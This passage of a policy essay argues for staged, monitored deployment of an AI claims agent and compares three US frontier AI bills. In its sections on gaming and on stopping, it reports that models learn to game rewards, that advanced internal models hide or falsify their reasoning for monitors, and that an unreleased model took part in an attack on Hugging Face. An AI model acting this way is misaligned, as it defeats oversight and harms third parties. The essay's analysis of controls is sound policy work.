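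The supplier can easily make the agent arrange a phone call, but the repaired version has to start again with 3,000 claims. If the repair is ready by the end of April, the new version can finish the third stage in October but cannot reach the fourth that year, which is a long delay for such an easy repair. An agency could let the outside body shorten the repeat for simple repairs, but the supplier might then describe every repair as simple.

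### How the clauses depend on each other

Without the officials' group, 105 closed claims would mean little, because nobody would know that about 35 was normal. If the agency had the comparison but had dismissed its officials, the outside body would find the fault on day 10 but could only let the agent keep closing claims or leave 1,600 people a day without a decision. It would probably let the agent continue. Monitoring is therefore worth paying for only if clause 5 is in place.

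Without monitoring, the agency would expand on schedule whatever the agent did, so small stages would only delay the harm. If the agency monitored the agent but gave it every claim from the start, it would find the fault just as fast, but after far more people had lost their claims. The agent would have handled 8,000 claims in the first week instead of 1,750. The agency would also have no comparison group, because no officials would be deciding claims.

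An expiry date is meant to catch problems too small or too slow to trigger a stop. An agent that gets 6% of claims wrong instead of 5% would make 4,000 more mistakes a year, yet it has about an 85% chance of passing any one stage. By pooling the evidence in December, the body can detect a gap half as large as it could from a single stage. Without that evidence, it would have to renew the permission relying on the agency's assurances, or end it without knowing whether the agent performed well.

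### Three proposals in Congress

In late 2026, members of the US Congress had three substantial proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law. Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

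All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim and colleagues explain. They differ in who examines a model and in what happens if the government does nothing. The table's details on FRONTIER's emergency orders come from the July version, as summarized in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | What happens if nobody acts |
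|---|---|---|---|
| Draft rule for the benefits agency | Outside body | Results from use, compared with officials' results | The agent stops after 12 months, or 60 days later if the body is late |
| FRONTIER | Company, unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes | Assessments by licensed private verifiers | The model stays in use, and any emergency order lapses after 45 or 90 days |
| MONITOR | Government, through a licence | Assessments by independent verifiers | The model stays unreleased |
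| SAFE AI | Commerce Secretary can block release | Tests by government evaluators inside the company, against government standards | A model that meets the standards can go ahead |

FRONTIER's emergency orders expire unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can also demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. These safeguards would have helped Anthropic in June 2026, when the government, with no published standard, forced it to withdraw two models. They work less well when officials cannot yet explain a danger, because the uncertainty then favours continued use.

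The July version of FRONTIER also relied on forecasts. It defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable, material risk" of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough for the model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh that risk. If a company can't predict its model's effects, neither the company nor its verifier can reliably make that comparison.

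The Foundation for American Innovation defends FRONTIER's light approach, arguing that licensed verifiers can draw on the industry's expertise and keep up with changing practice better than technical standards written into law, while the Commerce Department steps in only when a catastrophe is imminent. That is a good reason to keep test methods out of a statute, but waiting for imminent danger leaves very little time. Under the July version, a verifier that found such a danger had up to 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, while OpenAI's models took thousands of actions against Hugging Face within hours.

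MONITOR's default is the closest to the draft rule's because it does not treat silence as permission. But approval before release must rely on pre-deployment assessments, and those missed the faults in GPT-4o and Amsterdam's Smart Check. A licence would protect people better if it covered a limited release and the developer had to earn each expansion.

SAFE AI goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, whether or not anyone foresaw them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. Hashim sees the proposal's main weakness as the 18-month delay before most of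 it would take effect, although the emergency powers would start almost immediately.

None of these proposals would have caught the fault in March, because closing 16,000 benefit claims is not the kind of catastrophe they address. They mainly regulate the companies that build frontier models, while the draft regulates an agency that uses one. A country could sensibly adopt both kinds of rule. The July version of FRONTIER explicitly left states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI.

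### Delay, capacity and gaming

Staging delays the benefits of a good system. If the agent is safe and decides claims three weeks faster than officials, 270,000 people in the first year would wait longer under the draft than if the agent decided 90% of claims from the start. They would wait 810,000 extra weeks in total, and some would fall behind on their rent. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI had the same complaint about its limited preview of GPT-5.6, which Sam Altman announced as "Bad news".

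The agency could reduce this drawback by expanding the system's use for approvals faster than for refusals. A person who gets a quick approval benefits at once, and the agency can absorb the loss if the approval was a mistake. This works only if the agency promises not to recover the money later. Otherwise, it could repeat some of the harm of Robodebt.

Regulators may also be too weak to do their part. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that this could alter the centre's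 findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more money.

A new law does not automatically fix this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the July bill does little to establish the office that would carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised another proposed framework that requires the government to evaluate each model but lets the developer release it if the evaluation misses a deadline. An underfunded evaluator could miss those deadlines, allowing models to be released without a completed evaluation.

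The draft needs less capacity than a frontier regulator would. If a second decision takes an hour, 8,800 of them would occupy about five and a half people for a year, and the body would also need analysts and investigators. The agency could pay for this through a fixed levy that it can't withhold when the results are bad. If the outside body still can't keep up, the agent stops growing and eventually stops working. A hostile government could therefore shut down a useful system by underfunding the body, but claimants could still turn to the officials.

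The agency, the supplier and the agent may all learn to do well on the measures without serving people better. Mills reported for Axios in November that models trained by trial and error get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable. The draft makes this harder by choosing which claims get a second decision only after the agent has finished with them, so the agent can't treat those claims differently. The body should also keep some of the 20 outcomes secret and change them each year. The supplier must never train the agent on the body's results. OpenAI in effect did the same with GPT-4o by training it on users' approval.

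### Rivals who are not bound

A company that accepts strict conditions may lose business to one that doesn't. The benefits agency faces little of this risk because claimants cannot take their claims elsewhere. It can also put the same conditions in its contract with any supplier, including a foreign one.

The problem is serious for frontier developers. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) supports independent monitors inside AI companies and argues that only legislation can require them at every company. A national law would still not cover developers abroad. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Until such an effort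 succeeds, a country can control which systems its hospitals and ministries use, but it can't stop a foreign laboratory from building a dangerous system.

### Candour and silence

The draft has a serious flaw if it applies only to deployers that admit they cannot predict the effects. Suppose two suppliers offer the agency similar agents. One says it doesn't know how claimants will respond, so it has to start with 3,000 claims. The other predicts "no significant adverse effects" and starts with 400,000. The second supplier gains most of a year's revenue by making a vague prediction, so the next honest supplier will make one too.

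The rule therefore needs another clause:

> Clause 7. Clauses 1 to 6 apply whatever the impact statement predicts.

A supplier with good forecasts should still be able to benefit from them. The outside body could shorten the gaps between stages for a supplier whose earlier numerical forecasts were right, but not for one that had made only vague forecasts.

A supplier can also save money by staying silent after the launch. Suppose it discovers a fault, and reporting it would lead to a pause that costs $1 million. If it says nothing, there is a 20% chance that someone else finds the fault, and the supplier then faces the same pause plus a fine. Hiding the fault costs less on average unless the fine exceeds $4 million. If the chance of discovery is 50%, a fine of just over $1 million is enough to make reporting cheaper.

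Protecting people who report their employer is one way to raise that chance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the July bill gave whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. A rule should also fine suppliers for concealing a surprise, but not for the surprise itself, though they would still have to compensate the people they harmed.

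The word "foreseeable" in a legal definition may create a similar incentive. Courts usually ask what a reasonable company could have foreseen, so a developer can't escape liability just by claiming ignorance. But a memo that describes a danger is good evidence that the developer did foresee it, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody write the memo. Defining incidents by what happened would avoid this.

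### When no first stage is small enough

Under the draft, a few people may wrongly lose a payment before anyone knows how often this happens. That risk is defensible because the agency can find those people and repay them. A staged rollout would not be defensible if the first harm could be an engineered pandemic, because the rollout itself could cause the pandemic before anyone detected the danger.

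Suppose a single misuse of a model could kill a million people. After 3,000 uses without a disaster, the upper bound on the rate is still one in 1,000, which allows for an average of 1,000 deaths per use. To be confident that a million further uses would cause less than one death on average, the developer would first need about three trillion uses without a disaster. Monitoring would only record the deaths, and withdrawal or an expiry date would come too late to prevent them.

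A regulator should therefore ask, before setting any stage, whether the first detectable harm could be one that nobody would accept. Requiring proof that a system will never contribute to a catastrophe could forbid everything, even a newsletter tool, so the regulator should look for a specific way the harm could happen, such as a model that helps untrained people make biological weapons. If testers have found that ability, or cannot rule it out, the developer has to show that its safeguards would prevent the first case, and should not deploy the model if it can't. The benefits agent would pass this check easily if it could reach only benefit records.

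The dispute inside Anthropic and OpenAI is partly about whether their strongest models have reached this point. Mills reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release these models. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, but others are unconvinced and want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

Those who want to stop have a strong argument that monitoring may fail. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", which would defeat many existing methods of control. Sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for the people monitoring them. If a model can do this reliably, a first stage without problems might show only that the model behaved well while people were watching. Some employees also fear that executives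 will put profit ahead of safety.

The companies' replies offer some support for continuing carefully. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Stopping would also mean losing advances like the major results in mathematics that unreleased models have recently produced, and a permanent halt would give up a great deal if the control problem is fixable.

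Internal use is also deployment, and a rule that covered only public release would leave out the people and systems that an internal model can reach. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The rule would therefore still need to cover internal use under the compromise some people favour, in which companies keep their strongest models to themselves and sell products made with them.

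Anyone who wants to continue should have to specify a test that a dangerous model would fail even if it were trying to pass, and that could not itself cause the disaster. If they can, the developer can run the test and regulators can discuss a first stage. Until then, the developer should not use the model, inside the company or outside it, for anything that could lead to such a harm. It should also stop training if training alone could cause the harm, for instance because the model can act on other systems while it learns.
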